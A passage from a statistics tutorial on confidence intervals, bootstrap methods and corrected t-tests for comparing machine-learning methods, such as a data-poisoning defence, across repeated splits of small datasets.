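Adding this up over the n trials and dividing by n − 1 turns the first two terms into the variances of the two methods, s_B² and s_A². The products in the last term become the covariance, which equals r·s_A·s_B, where r is the correlation between the two scores. Therefore

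s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B.

In the constructed example, s_A is 5.0, s_B is 4.0 and r is 0.7, so s_d² = 25 + 16 − 28 = 13 and s_d = 3.61 points. The standard error of the mean difference is 3.61 / √30 = 0.66 points.

Pairing reduces the variance by 28. If each method had run on its own splits with its own corrupt workers, r would be about zero and the variance would be 41 instead of 13, so the researcher would need about 3.2 times as many trials (41/13) to get the same standard error. The formula also explains why sharing a seed hardly helped Xu and colleagues, whose paired networks ended up very different. If r were negative, for instance because the splits that suit one method hurt the other, pairing would make the interval wider.

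### The normal and Student t intervals

Both of these intervals have the form

mean difference ± multiplier × standard error.

The normal interval multiplies the standard error by 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent values is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the values. For the constructed example, the normal interval is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.658, or 0.71 to 3.29 points.

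This treats s_d as if it were known exactly. With only a few trials, s_d is a rough estimate, and when it is too small, the interval is too narrow. Student's t interval allows for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the number of trials. The multiplier is 2.776 for 5 trials, 2.262 for 10, 2.045 for 30 and 1.984 for 100. For the constructed example, the t interval is 2.0 ± 2.045 × 0.658, or 0.65 to 3.35 points.

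If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the t interval contains the true value in exactly 95% of repetitions. The 30 trials are not fully independent, because they all split the same 500 rows, so the interval needs a separate correction that widens it. Without one, coverage can fall far below 95%. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that nominal 95% intervals from cross-validation had average coverage of about 55% on more than 1,800 benchmark datasets.

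A researcher who ignored the pairing would compute the standard error as √(25/30 + 16/30) = 1.17. With a multiplier of about 2.00, the interval runs from −0.34 to 4.34. This interval includes zero, while the paired interval from the same scores does not. If a paper publishes only two means and two standard deviations, readers cannot work out r and can compute only the wider interval. Publishing the score of every trial lets them compute the paired one.

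### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong check

Many papers draw a separate interval around each method's average and treat overlap as a sign that the methods do not differ. In the constructed example, the separate t intervals are 78.1 to 81.9 for plain averaging and 80.5 to 83.5 for trimmed mean. They overlap by more than a point, even though the paired interval on the difference excludes zero.

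The difference must exceed the sum of the half-widths, here 1.87 + 1.49 = 3.36 points, before the two separate intervals stop overlapping. The unpaired interval on the difference excludes zero above 2.34 points, because independent errors partly cancel and their variances add instead of their standard deviations. The paired interval excludes zero above only 1.35 points, because it also removes the variation that the two methods share. Checking for overlap can therefore miss real differences. If two separate t intervals from the same trials do not overlap, however, the paired interval always excludes zero, because s_d can never exceed s_A + s_B.

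*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a study of how much training data a network saves when its design reflects a symmetry in the problem, gives the same reason for putting its intervals on the paired differences. Readers like to compare bars by eye, however, and *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) constructs intervals for which checking the overlap is a valid test, unlike ordinary 95% intervals.

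### Three bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap replaces the assumption of a normal distribution with resampling. It treats the observed differences as a stand-in for all the differences that could have occurred. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw n differences at random from the n observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
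2. Compute the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, typically 10,000.
4. Sort the resampled means and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as the ends of the interval.

Krishnamachari advises resampling the paired differences and not the two methods' scores separately, since separate resampling would throw away the pairing.

The five constructed trials listed earlier are few enough to calculate everything exactly. Their differences are −4, +5, +3, +2 and +4, which also average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 3.54 and a standard error of 1.58. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of their means, about −1.2, to the 97.5th, about 4.2.

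The bootstrap-t resamples the t statistic instead of the mean. For each resample, the researcher computes the mean d̄* and the standard error SE* of that resample, and from them

t* = (d̄* − d̄) / SE*.

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, called q_low and q_high, then replace the multipliers from the t table:

d̄ − q_high × SE to d̄ − q_low × SE.

The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval, and vice versa. For the five trials, q_low is about −1.8 and q_high about 6.0, which gives an interval of −7.5 to 4.9. The interval extends much further down than up because of the single large loss. If the true distribution has a long tail of losses, five trials may include too few of them.

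The third version, BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), keeps the resampled means but changes the percentiles at which it cuts them. It uses two numbers. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled means that fall below the observed mean, converted into standard deviations of a normal distribution. It is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration a measures skew. To calculate it, the researcher leaves out each difference in turn and looks at how unevenly the mean moves. The lower cut is then at the percentile

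Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) ),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value, and the upper cut uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. For the five trials, z₀ is −0.08 and a is −0.085. The cuts move from 2.5% and 97.5% to about 0.5% and 93.8%, and the interval becomes −2.2 to 4.0.

| Interval for the five constructed trials | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
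| Normal | −1.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Student t | −2.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −1.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| BCa | −2.2 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Bootstrap-t | −7.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 |

All five intervals include zero, but the widest is more than twice as wide as the narrowest. With so few trials, the choice of method affects the interval about as much as the data do.

### Too narrow when trials are few

It is tempting to use the bootstrap for small samples and the classical formulas for large ones. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this backward, because the percentile interval is too narrow in small samples. There are two causes. Resampling reproduces the spread of the observed values around their own mean, which amounts to dividing by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance. The method also has nothing like the larger t multiplier to allow for a badly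 estimated spread. For symmetric data, the percentile interval is approximately

mean ± 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) × s_d/√n,

so its expected width relative to the t interval is √((n − 1)/n) × 1.96/t:

| Trials | √((n − 1)/n) | 1.96/t | Product | Narrower than the t interval by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.958 | 0.94 | 6% |
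| 100 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.98 | 2% |

The five constructed trials came out close to this, with a percentile interval 38% narrower than the t interval. For normal data, according to Hesterberg, an interval of this width misses the true value on each side 7.7% of the time with 5 observations, 4.8% with 10 and 3.0% with 40, instead of the intended 2.5%. Coverage is therefore about 85%, 90% and 94%. Using more extreme percentiles of the resampled means, such as 0.1% and 99.9% with five observations, helps a great deal, although coverage with only five is still poor. BCa does not solve the problem, because it corrects for bias and skew but not for narrowness.

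Bootstrap intervals exclude zero too often when there are very few trials. A resampled mean always lies between the smallest and largest observed differences, so if all the differences have the same sign, no percentile or BCa interval can include zero. If two methods are equally good and ties are impossible, three paired differences all have the same sign in one experiment out of four. A 95% interval would therefore exclude zero at least 25% of the time instead of 5%. With five trials, it would still do so at least 6.25% of the time.

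*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) compared image and text classifiers using three paired seeds. On a news-classification task, a modified model gained 1.03 points, with a BCa interval of 0.76 to 1.20, which excludes zero. However, a test that randomly flips the signs of the three differences gave p = 0.24, close to the smallest value three differences allow. Du recommended claiming an improvement only if both the interval and the test support it. Bootstrap-t has the opposite problem with three trials. In 3 of the 27 possible resamples, all the values are the same, so the standard error is zero, t* is infinite and the interval has no finite ends.

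In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested how many runs percentile bootstrap intervals need in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. They ran eight algorithms on 14 tasks about 334,000 times per combination and treated those scores as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 evaluations at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, and counted how often the 95% intervals missed the true score. The intervals became reliable only from 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on how the tasks were weighted and the scores normalised. (For equal weights, the paper gives the threshold as 50 runs in one place and over 100 in another.) Influential papers in the field had often used one, three or five runs. These intervals were for scores combined over many tasks, so the thresholds do not carry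 over directly to a paired difference on one table.

Newer studies point the same way, though they mostly examine right-or-wrong answers. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), and percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, including in paired comparisons of two models. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumed distribution of possible accuracies and update it with the data. Their main simulations favoured the Bayesian method by drawing the true accuracies from that same distribution, but in checks with other distributions the method generally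 did at least as well as the normal interval.

Each trial's score is an average over 100 test rows, so the per-trial differences are usually closer to normal than single right-or-wrong answers are. The t interval is a sensible default for 30 such differences if they aren't strongly skewed. In the constructed example, the bootstrap percentile interval would be about 0.73 to 3.27, close to the t interval of 0.65 to 3.35. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap for most computing experiments but prefers the t interval below about eight runs.

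### What to resample

The bootstrap can resample seeds, test rows, patients or whole trials, and each choice measures a different source of uncertainty. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a comparison of ways to improve language models' answers, resampled its 150 test questions because the results were meant to generalise to new questions.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, show how much the choice can matter. They tested detectors for prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. Such detectors often block harmless messages about computer security, so they added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data of two of their detectors, both fine-tuned language models. They trained each detector with and without these examples, using five seeds each time. The detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, wrongly blocked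 46.1% of 872 harmless messages from public sources without the added examples and 39.0% with them, a drop of 7.1 points.

Resampling the test messages gave a 95% interval of −8.4 to −5.8 points, which excludes zero. A paired t-test on the five pairs of seeds gave p = 0.13, which corresponds to a t interval of roughly −17 to +3 points, about eight times as wide.

Both calculations are valid. The interval over messages is about whether these trained detectors would still differ on other messages of the same kind, and they almost certainly would. The test over seeds is about whether the extra examples would help again if someone trained new detectors, and five pairs are too few to settle that. Shire and Kim treat the second question as the relevant one, because the change was made to the training, and they call the improvement suggestive rather than established. A buyer choosing between two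 finished detectors would care more about the first question.

Changing the seed shows no uncertainty in a model that comes out identical every time, as another of Shire and Kim's detectors, a logistic regression, did. Only resampling the messages would show any uncertainty in that model. Extra seeds also can't make up for a small test set. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) tested on scans of 38 lesions from 26 patients and notes that retraining the models did not add independent test cases. It resampled whole patients, because lesions in the same patient are related, and scored both methods on the same resampled patients.

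A claim about new training runs and new test cases has to account for random variation in both. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) does this by drawing both participants and seeds with replacement in every resample, instead of averaging its five seeds first. In the symmetry study, a two-level bootstrap that included five seeds widened the interval for one main comparison to [−0.63, 1.72], which includes zero.

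*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses simulations to compare several ways of resampling rows grouped by person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling whole people and keeping all their texts gave intervals that covered the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling people and then texts within each person raised coverage to 94.7%. With only about three texts per person, this two-stage method gave intervals that were too wide.

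In the constructed example, the differences between trials already reflect both kinds of chance, so each resample should draw whole trials, keeping both scores together, rather than single predictions. Resampling the 500 rows of the table and rerunning everything can give badly wrong intervals. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found that intervals from rerunning cross-validation on resampled tables covered the true value only 22.4% of the time for decision trees. This is probably because a resampled table contains duplicate rows, and a tree that has memorised a row in training gets its copy right in testing. None of these schemes supports a claim about other datasets, which requires resampling whole datasets.

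### Scores at a limit, skewed scores and collapses

A good defence often pushes the attack success rate to 0% in every trial. The standard deviation is then zero, and the normal, t and percentile bootstrap intervals all shrink to a single point, as if the defence could never fail. Near 0% or 100%, the normal and t intervals can also include impossible values, such as a success rate of −2%. Bowyer and colleagues saw both problems on a real benchmark with 20 questions. Shire and Kim left out the bootstrap intervals for one metric because its values were too close to the maximum for the intervals to be reliable.

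For a proportion, the Wilson interval avoids these problems. If an event happened in a share p of n independent cases, the interval is

( np + z²/2 ± z·√( np(1 − p) + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval is similar to adding two successes and two failures to the data. If the attack never succeeded in 30 trials, the Wilson interval for the share of trials in which it would succeed at least once is 0% to 11%. In Anglin's simulations, the coverage of the normal interval for proportions fell to 60% or less in some cases with high proportions and small samples, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. For metrics without a simple formula, Anglin proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before the percentile bootstrap, which kept coverage at or above 95% in nearly all the simulations with independent cases.

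Plain averaging might do nearly as well as trimmed mean in most trials but fail badly when the two corrupt workers hold the most influential rows. The differences would then be skewed, with most of them small and a few very large. The t interval is symmetric and cannot reflect this. Hesterberg simulated samples from the exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, to find how many observations each method needs before each end of a 95% interval misses the true mean between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time. The bootstrap-t needed about 100, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the t interval about 5,000. That is a strict standard, and below 35 observations the t interval was still more accurate than the percentile interval. With 30 to 100 skewed differences, computing both the t and bootstrap-t intervals is worthwhile. If they differ substantially, the result depends on how often rare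 events occur, and more trials are needed.

The extreme case is a defence that sometimes fails badly, for example because a filter deletes nearly every row of a rare class. Suppose, in a variant of the constructed example, that a filter beats the baseline by exactly 4 points in 27 trials and loses by 16 points in the other three. The mean difference is again 2.0 points, with a t interval of −0.3 to 4.3, even though no trial produced a difference near 2 points.

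The gain when the filter works (4 points) and the share of trials in which it collapses (3 of 30, or 10%) describe this better than a single mean. The Wilson interval for that share is 3% to 26%. The normal interval is −1% to 21%, but a share can't be negative, and the upper limit is too low. The researcher should decide what counts as a collapse before seeing the scores, and should still report the mean over all 30 trials, because dropping the collapses would make an uncertain gain of 2 points look like a certain gain of 4.

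Small experiments are especially likely to miss these collapses. If a filter collapses in 10% of trials, the chance that five trials include no collapse is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Without a collapse, a researcher running five seeds would see a gain of 4 points in every trial and report an interval of zero width.

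## When every seed re-splits the same small dataset

The 30 trials of the constructed example gave a 95% t interval of 0.65 to 3.35 points in favour of trimmed mean. But the trials are not independent, because any two share, on average, 20 of their 100 test rows and 320 of their 400 training rows. If the dataset happens to contain unusually many rows on which trimmed mean does well, those rows will help it in trial after trial, and running more trials will not reveal that the dataset is unusual.

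### Two questions about one table

The researcher may want to know how the two methods compare on these particular 500 rows. The same-table difference measures this as trimmed mean's average lead over all of the roughly 10¹⁰⁷ ways to choose 100 test rows from the 500. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) compares a trial to a draw from a hat that holds the result of every possible split. With the dataset fixed, these draws are independent, so the ordinary confidence interval is valid for the same-table difference.

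More often, the researcher wants to know how the methods would compare on new data from the same source, such as the next 500 patients at the same hospital. The new-table difference is trimmed mean's lead, averaged over many tables of 500 rows from that source. The 30 differences all come from re-splitting one such table, so their spread doesn't show how much results vary from table to table. The interval from 0.65 to 3.35 is therefore too narrow for the new-table difference.

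A paper that recommends a defence is almost always making a claim about new data, because the 500 labels in the dataset are already known. Yet researchers often use the ordinary calculation. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) calls it popular, usually with 30 or more random splits, and advises against it. The overlap between splits probably also explains much of the poor coverage that *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found for cross-validation intervals.

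Extra trials make this worse. The ordinary interval keeps shrinking around the same-table difference, which may lie several points from the new-table difference.

### Deriving the correction

Suppose there are J trials. Across all the tables that the source could have produced, let each trial's difference have variance σ², and let the differences from two trials on the same table have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

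Var(d̄) = ( Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ² ) / J² = σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J ).

The variance of the mean is σ²/J when the trials are independent (ρ = 0), but when ρ is positive it never falls below ρσ², however large J becomes.

There is a second problem. The trials on one table tend to be high or low together, so they lie closer to each other than differences from separate tables would. The observed variance s_d² is therefore too small, and its average value is σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the variance of the mean by this gives the factor by which to multiply s_d²:

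( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J ) / (1 − ρ) = 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

The ordinary calculation uses only the 1/J.

It remains to find ρ, which nobody can work out from the trials themselves. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with an approximation. Imagine that each row has a fixed value, the amount by which trimmed mean does better or worse than plain averaging on that row, and that this value does not depend on which rows the models trained on. Let v be the variance of these values, n₁ the number of training rows, n₂ the number of test rows and n their sum. Then:

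1. A trial's difference is the average of n₂ row values, so its variance is v/n₂.
2. Two random test sets share n₂²/n rows on average. Each shared row adds v/n₂² to the covariance, which comes to v/n.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, (v/n) / (v/n₂) = n₂/n.

If a fifth of the table is used for testing, two test sets have a fifth of their rows in common, and the correlation is 0.2. Putting n₂/n in place of ρ turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n₂/n₁, so the corrected standard error is

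s_d × √( 1/J + n₂/n₁ ).

The researcher then builds the t interval as before, with the multiplier for J trials. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, presents the same method as the "correlated t-test".

The formula also applies to repeated cross-validation, where J is the total number of folds across all repeats. TabArena uses ten repeats of three-fold cross-validation for its smallest tables, so J is 30 and n₂/n₁ is 1/2. This makes the corrected standard error four times the ordinary one.

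### Testing the correction on 500 samples

To check an interval for new tables, a researcher needs many tables from one source. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 rows each from Letter Recognition, a dataset of 20,000 examples. On each sample they compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training row. They had weakened the nearest-neighbour classifier until it was about as accurate as the tree.

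Nadeau and Bengio set every test to raise a false alarm 10% of the time, meaning it should find a difference between equally good methods in one experiment out of ten. In the conference version of their paper, they report that the ordinary t-test on repeated splits had a "ridiculously high" false-alarm rate, while the corrected test stayed at about 10%. When they trained on 90% of each sample and tested on the rest, the corrected test was either on target or slightly too cautious.

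Using more than 15 splits did little to improve the corrected test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, because the extra splits barely shrink the corrected standard error. With 90% of the rows used for training, raising the number of splits, J, from 15 to 25 reduces it by only 8%, compared with 23% for the ordinary standard error.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a second method, conservative Z, which doesn't require a guess about ρ. The researcher randomly divides the table into two halves and runs the whole repeated-split comparison on each half. The halves share no rows, so their results are independent, and half the squared difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a half-table result. The researcher averages this estimate over several random divisions. However, half a table provides smaller training sets, and models trained on fewer rows usually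 vary more, so the estimate tends to be too large and the interval too wide. The method also takes many more training runs.

### The constructed example, corrected

In the constructed example, n₂/n₁ is 100/400 = 0.25 and s_d is 3.61 points, so the corrected standard error is

3.61 × √( 1/30 + 0.25 ) = 1.92 points,

up from 0.66. The t statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error, falls from 3.04 to 1.04. The interval becomes 2.0 ± 2.045 × 1.919, or −1.92 to 5.92 points.

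If the researcher ran more trials and the mean and standard deviation of the differences stayed the same, the results would be:

| Trials | Ordinary t | Ordinary interval | Corrected t | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | −0.58 to 4.58 | 0.94 | −2.83 to 6.83 |
| 30 | 3.04 | 0.65 to 3.35 | 1.04 | −1.92 to 5.92 |
| 100 | 5.55 | 1.28 to 2.72 | 1.09 | −1.65 to 5.65 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 1.78 to 2.22 | 1.11 | −1.54 to 5.54 |

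With 1,000 trials, the ordinary interval gives the same-table difference to within a quarter of a point. The corrected interval hardly narrows, because its standard error cannot fall below 3.61 × √0.25 = 1.80 points however many seeds the researcher runs. A single test on 500 independent rows would have this same standard error if each row had a fixed value, as in the derivation.

Changing the split sizes does not lower this limit. With 450 training rows and 50 test rows, n₂/n₁ drops to 1/9, but each trial is noisier because its test set is smaller. Under the fixed-value approximation, the two effects cancel and the limit is still 1.80.

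More rows would lower the limit in the constructed example, to 0.90 points for a table of 2,000 similar rows. Likewise, *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study that predicts cognitive abilities from brain scans, notes that only more subjects raise the corrected t in its tests, in proportion to the square root of their number.

The corrected interval is consistent with anything from a true lead of nearly six points for trimmed mean to a deficit of almost two, so it does not show that trimmed mean is useless. With 30 trials and this much spread, the observed lead would have to be about 3.9 points for the interval to exclude zero.

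A gain that looks significant can also lose its significance after correction with the 90/10 splits that Nadeau and Bengio favoured. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example with 50 such splits, an average gain of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The correction lowers t from 4.42 to 1.73, which raises the p-value from 0.00006 to 0.09.

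Many researchers now apply the correction routinely. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) uses it with 30 resamples per problem to decide whether one set of features wins, loses or ties.

### A benchmark of 13 interval methods

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) ran the largest independent check in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*. They compared 13 methods on 19 tabular problems with samples of 100 to 10,000 rows, though they ran the most compute-intensive methods only on the smaller samples. For each combination of problem, sample size and model, they drew 500 fresh samples, computed the intervals and counted how often these contained the true error, which they measured on 100,000 further rows.

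They first discarded methods whose coverage averaged more than 10 points below the intended 95% or whose intervals were typically about twice as wide as necessary. On samples of 100 and 500 rows, two of the remaining methods, conservative Z and nested cross-validation, had very accurate coverage with intervals only slightly too wide. Nested cross-validation runs a second cross-validation inside each training set and compares its estimate with the error on the rows left outside, which shows how far off cross-validation estimates tend to be.

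The corrected t interval also had excellent average coverage, but only when each split used 90% of the rows for training. The researchers recommend at least 25 splits, because fewer gave noticeably wider intervals. Several cheaper methods did worse:

- A single 90/10 split had coverage about four points too low on average, with much wider intervals than the corrected t.
- An interval based on ordinary cross-validation was narrow but somewhat too optimistic, and its coverage fell for decision trees as the number of folds rose.
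- The 5×2 method, which repeats two-fold cross-validation five times, mostly needed 5,000 rows or more before its coverage settled near 95%. For random forests it started at 90% on small samples and fell from there.

Their recommendations depend on the size of the table:

| Rows | Recommended method | Model fits per method compared |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nested cross-validation, 5 folds, at least 25 repeats | 625 |
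| Up to 100 | Conservative Z, 25 divisions, at least 10 splits each | 510 |
| More than 100 | Corrected t, 90/10 splits, at least 25 of them | 25 |
| More than 100 | Conservative Z, 10 divisions, 5 splits each | 105 |

On a 500-row table, conservative Z gives very slightly more accurate coverage than the corrected t, but its intervals are somewhat wider and it needs four times as much computation.

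The advice to train on 90% of the rows is meant for estimating the error of a model trained on the whole sample, as Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues wanted to do. A model trained on 80% of the sample is usually a little worse, so the interval centres on the wrong value. In the constructed example, the claim can be about training on 400 rows, and then 80/20 splits do not cause this bias. A researcher who wants to make a claim about training on all 500 rows should train on 90% of them.

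The researchers analysed three regression problems separately because every method had very poor coverage on them. These problems had extreme outliers, heavy-tailed targets or strongly correlated features. Coverage improved considerably with a loss that caps very large errors. Poor coverage may well be common in poisoned regression too, where one successful attack can produce an enormous squared error.

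The results carry over only partly to defences, because the benchmark measured the error of one method at a time and used unpoisoned data. Even the best intervals also tended to do worse for models with more randomness in their training, such as neural networks tuned with a limited search.

### Is the correlation right?

Nadeau and Bengio themselves call n₂/n a "very naive surrogate" for the true correlation. They expect it to work well when changing the training rows barely changes the model, as with a simple parametric model or a support vector machine. They expect it to work less well for decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods with few neighbours, whose predictions can change a lot from one training set to the next.

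Some evidence suggests that the approximation can be too pessimistic. If ρ were 0.2, repeated 80/20 splitting could never give a more precise estimate than a single test set five times as large. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* measured this gain. In its simulations, 200 splits were equivalent to about five times the test data for ridge regression, a stable linear method, which matches the approximation. For the more flexible random-features method, they were equivalent to about 15 times the test data. On real data, 20 splits sometimes gave more than a tenfold gain. However, these figures apply to the score of one method and exclude the variation that comes from the choice of training set.

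Training sets can push the correlation the other way, because they overlap far more than test sets do. *Beyond Differences* (2026), a paper on models that predict treatment effects, estimates the correlation as

ρ = (test overlap × share of variance from test rows) + (training overlap × remaining share).

In an 80/20 split, the test overlap is 0.2 and the training overlap is 0.8. If a fifth of the variance in the constructed example came from the training rows, ρ would be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the corrected standard error for 30 trials would rise from 1.92 to 2.56. The paper describes its estimate as deliberately cautious and keeps the Nadeau and Bengio factor for datasets where training uses the whole pool of rows.

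It would be better to estimate the variance without any guess, but no formula can do this correctly for every kind of data. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved this for cross-validation in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, and their proof also covers the paired difference between two methods. Suppose that n rows are divided into folds of m rows each, and let the value of a row be the difference between the two methods' errors on it. The variance of the average difference has three ingredients: the variance σ² of a single row's value, the covariance ω between two rows in the same fold, and the covariance γ between two rows in different folds. (Here σ² refers to one row, not to one trial as before.) The ingredients combine as

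(1/n)σ² + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ.

An estimator of this variance has to combine products of the observed values. These products have expected values σ² + μ², ω + μ² or γ + μ², depending on their type, where μ is the unknown true difference. To get the σ², ω and γ terms right, the weights on the products must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the μ² terms cancel only if the weights add up to 0, so no set of weights can do both.

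A single dataset gives only one cross-validation average, and one value is not enough to estimate the variance. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds does not help, because the new averages come from the same rows. Nadeau and Bengio proved a similar result for repeated random splits. The conservative Z test avoids this problem only because it estimates the variance for a smaller training set.

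Bengio and Grandvalet found in experiments that ignoring the covariances can produce an error as large as the variance when outliers make the model unstable. The theorem means that the case for the Nadeau and Bengio correction has to rest on simulations such as the ones above, not that the correction is bad.

### When each trial redraws the poison

The correction that suits ordinary benchmarks is probably too severe for poisoning experiments. The constructed trials share rows, but each one draws its corrupt workers, allocation and initialisation independently, and any variation from these choices lowers the correlation between trials.

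If half the variance of a single difference came from such independent choices and the rest behaved as Nadeau and Bengio assume, the correlation would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. With 30 trials, the standard error would be 3.61 × √(1/30 + 0.1/0.9) = 1.37 points, and the interval would be −0.80 to 4.80, which still includes zero. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were below about 0.04, which would require around four-fifths of the variance to come from independent choices.

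The researcher can measure that share by keeping one split fixed, redrawing everything else about 20 times, and repeating this for several splits. The variance of the difference within a split comes from the independent choices, and the remaining variance comes from the rows.

Redrawing the attack may matter less than it seems. An attacker who can flip any training label and looks for the most harmful flips will probably choose many of the same influential rows whenever they are in the training set. With 80/20 splits, each row is in the training set in about four trials out of five. The poison then depends on the dataset almost as much as the test scores do, so the case for relaxing the correction is weak when comparing data filters against this kind of attacker.

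### New rows, synthetic rows or two intervals

The cleanest solution is to give each trial its own table. If the source holds 15,000 rows, the researcher can cut them into 30 separate tables of 500 and run one trial on each. No two trials share a row, so ρ is zero and the ordinary t interval is valid for the new-table difference. The differences would probably vary a little more than they did on a single table. If the correlation there had been 0.2, their standard deviation would be about 4.03 points (√(13/0.8)). For a mean difference of 2.0 points, the interval would be 0.49 to 3.51, less than half as wide as the corrected one, because the same 30 training runs per method would use more data.

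Most small datasets have no such reserve. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* reports that among the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 rows. Researchers can, however, choose a large dataset and study small samples of it, as Nadeau and Bengio did with Letter Recognition. If that dataset has too few rows for samples that share none, drawing each sample at random still reduces the overlap. Two random 500-row samples from 20,000 rows share about 12 rows.

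A synthetic generator can produce as many rows as needed. In the synthetic experiments of *Beyond Differences*, every seed draws a fresh sample, so the paper uses the plain paired t-test there and applies the correction only to real data. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues needed at least 5.1 million rows per problem. They found only one suitable public dataset, the output of a physics simulation, and generated the other 18. For seven of these, they trained the language model GPT-2 on the rows of a real table, written as text, and sampled new rows from it. As a check, they trained random forests on real and on synthetic rows and tested both on real rows. On Adult, the first of the seven tables, the error was 14% after training on real rows and 16% after training on synthetic ones.

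The smallest table they used in this way had more than 45,000 rows. A generator fitted to only 500 rows would copy the chance patterns in those rows into every sample, so fresh draws would bring back the original problem in a form that is harder to notice. A generator with a known formula avoids this, but then the conclusion is about artificial data.

If only 500 rows exist, the researcher can report both intervals and say what each covers. For the constructed example, the report might read: "Over random splits of this table, trimmed mean scored 2.0 points higher than plain averaging (95% interval 0.65 to 3.35). For new tables of 500 rows from the same source, the corrected interval is −1.92 to 5.92." The first interval supports a claim about a benchmark table. Because the second includes zero, the evidence is too thin to recommend the defence on accuracy alone.

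Neither interval applies to data from other sources. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) tested ways of combining forecasts of how much work a software project will take. It used 100 splits of each of four project datasets and the corrected interval for each. It does not combine the four results into one estimate, because the correction accounts for repeated use of the same projects but does not turn a fixed dataset into a sample of organisations.

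## Testing whether a defence beats the baseline, or matches it on clean data

Researchers who propose a defence usually claim that it beats the baseline under attack and loses little accuracy on clean data. These claims need different tests. To show that the defence is better, researchers test the null hypothesis that the two methods don't differ, and look for a small p-value. A large p-value is not evidence that the methods are equal, so a claim of equal accuracy needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the accuracies differ by more than a user could accept.

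### Three tests on paired differences

The paired t-test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the sign-flip test all use the paired differences, one per trial. The five constructed trials listed earlier had differences of −4, +5, +3, +2 and +4 points, which are few enough to calculate each test by hand.

The null hypothesis of the paired t-test is that the true mean difference is zero. The researcher divides the observed mean by its standard error,

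t = d̄ / (s_d / √n),

and looks up how often Student's t distribution for n trials gives a value at least that far from zero. For the five trials, t = 2.0 / 1.58 = 1.26 and p = 0.27. The test and the t interval use the same numbers, so p falls below 0.05 exactly when the 95% t interval excludes zero. For all 30 constructed trials, t is 3.04 and p is 0.005.

The Wilcoxon test uses the order of the differences instead of their exact sizes. According to the documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero. The steps are:

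1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of the negative differences and, separately, those of the positive ones.
3. Take the smaller sum and work out how often random signs would give a sum that small.

| Trial | Difference | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | 1 |
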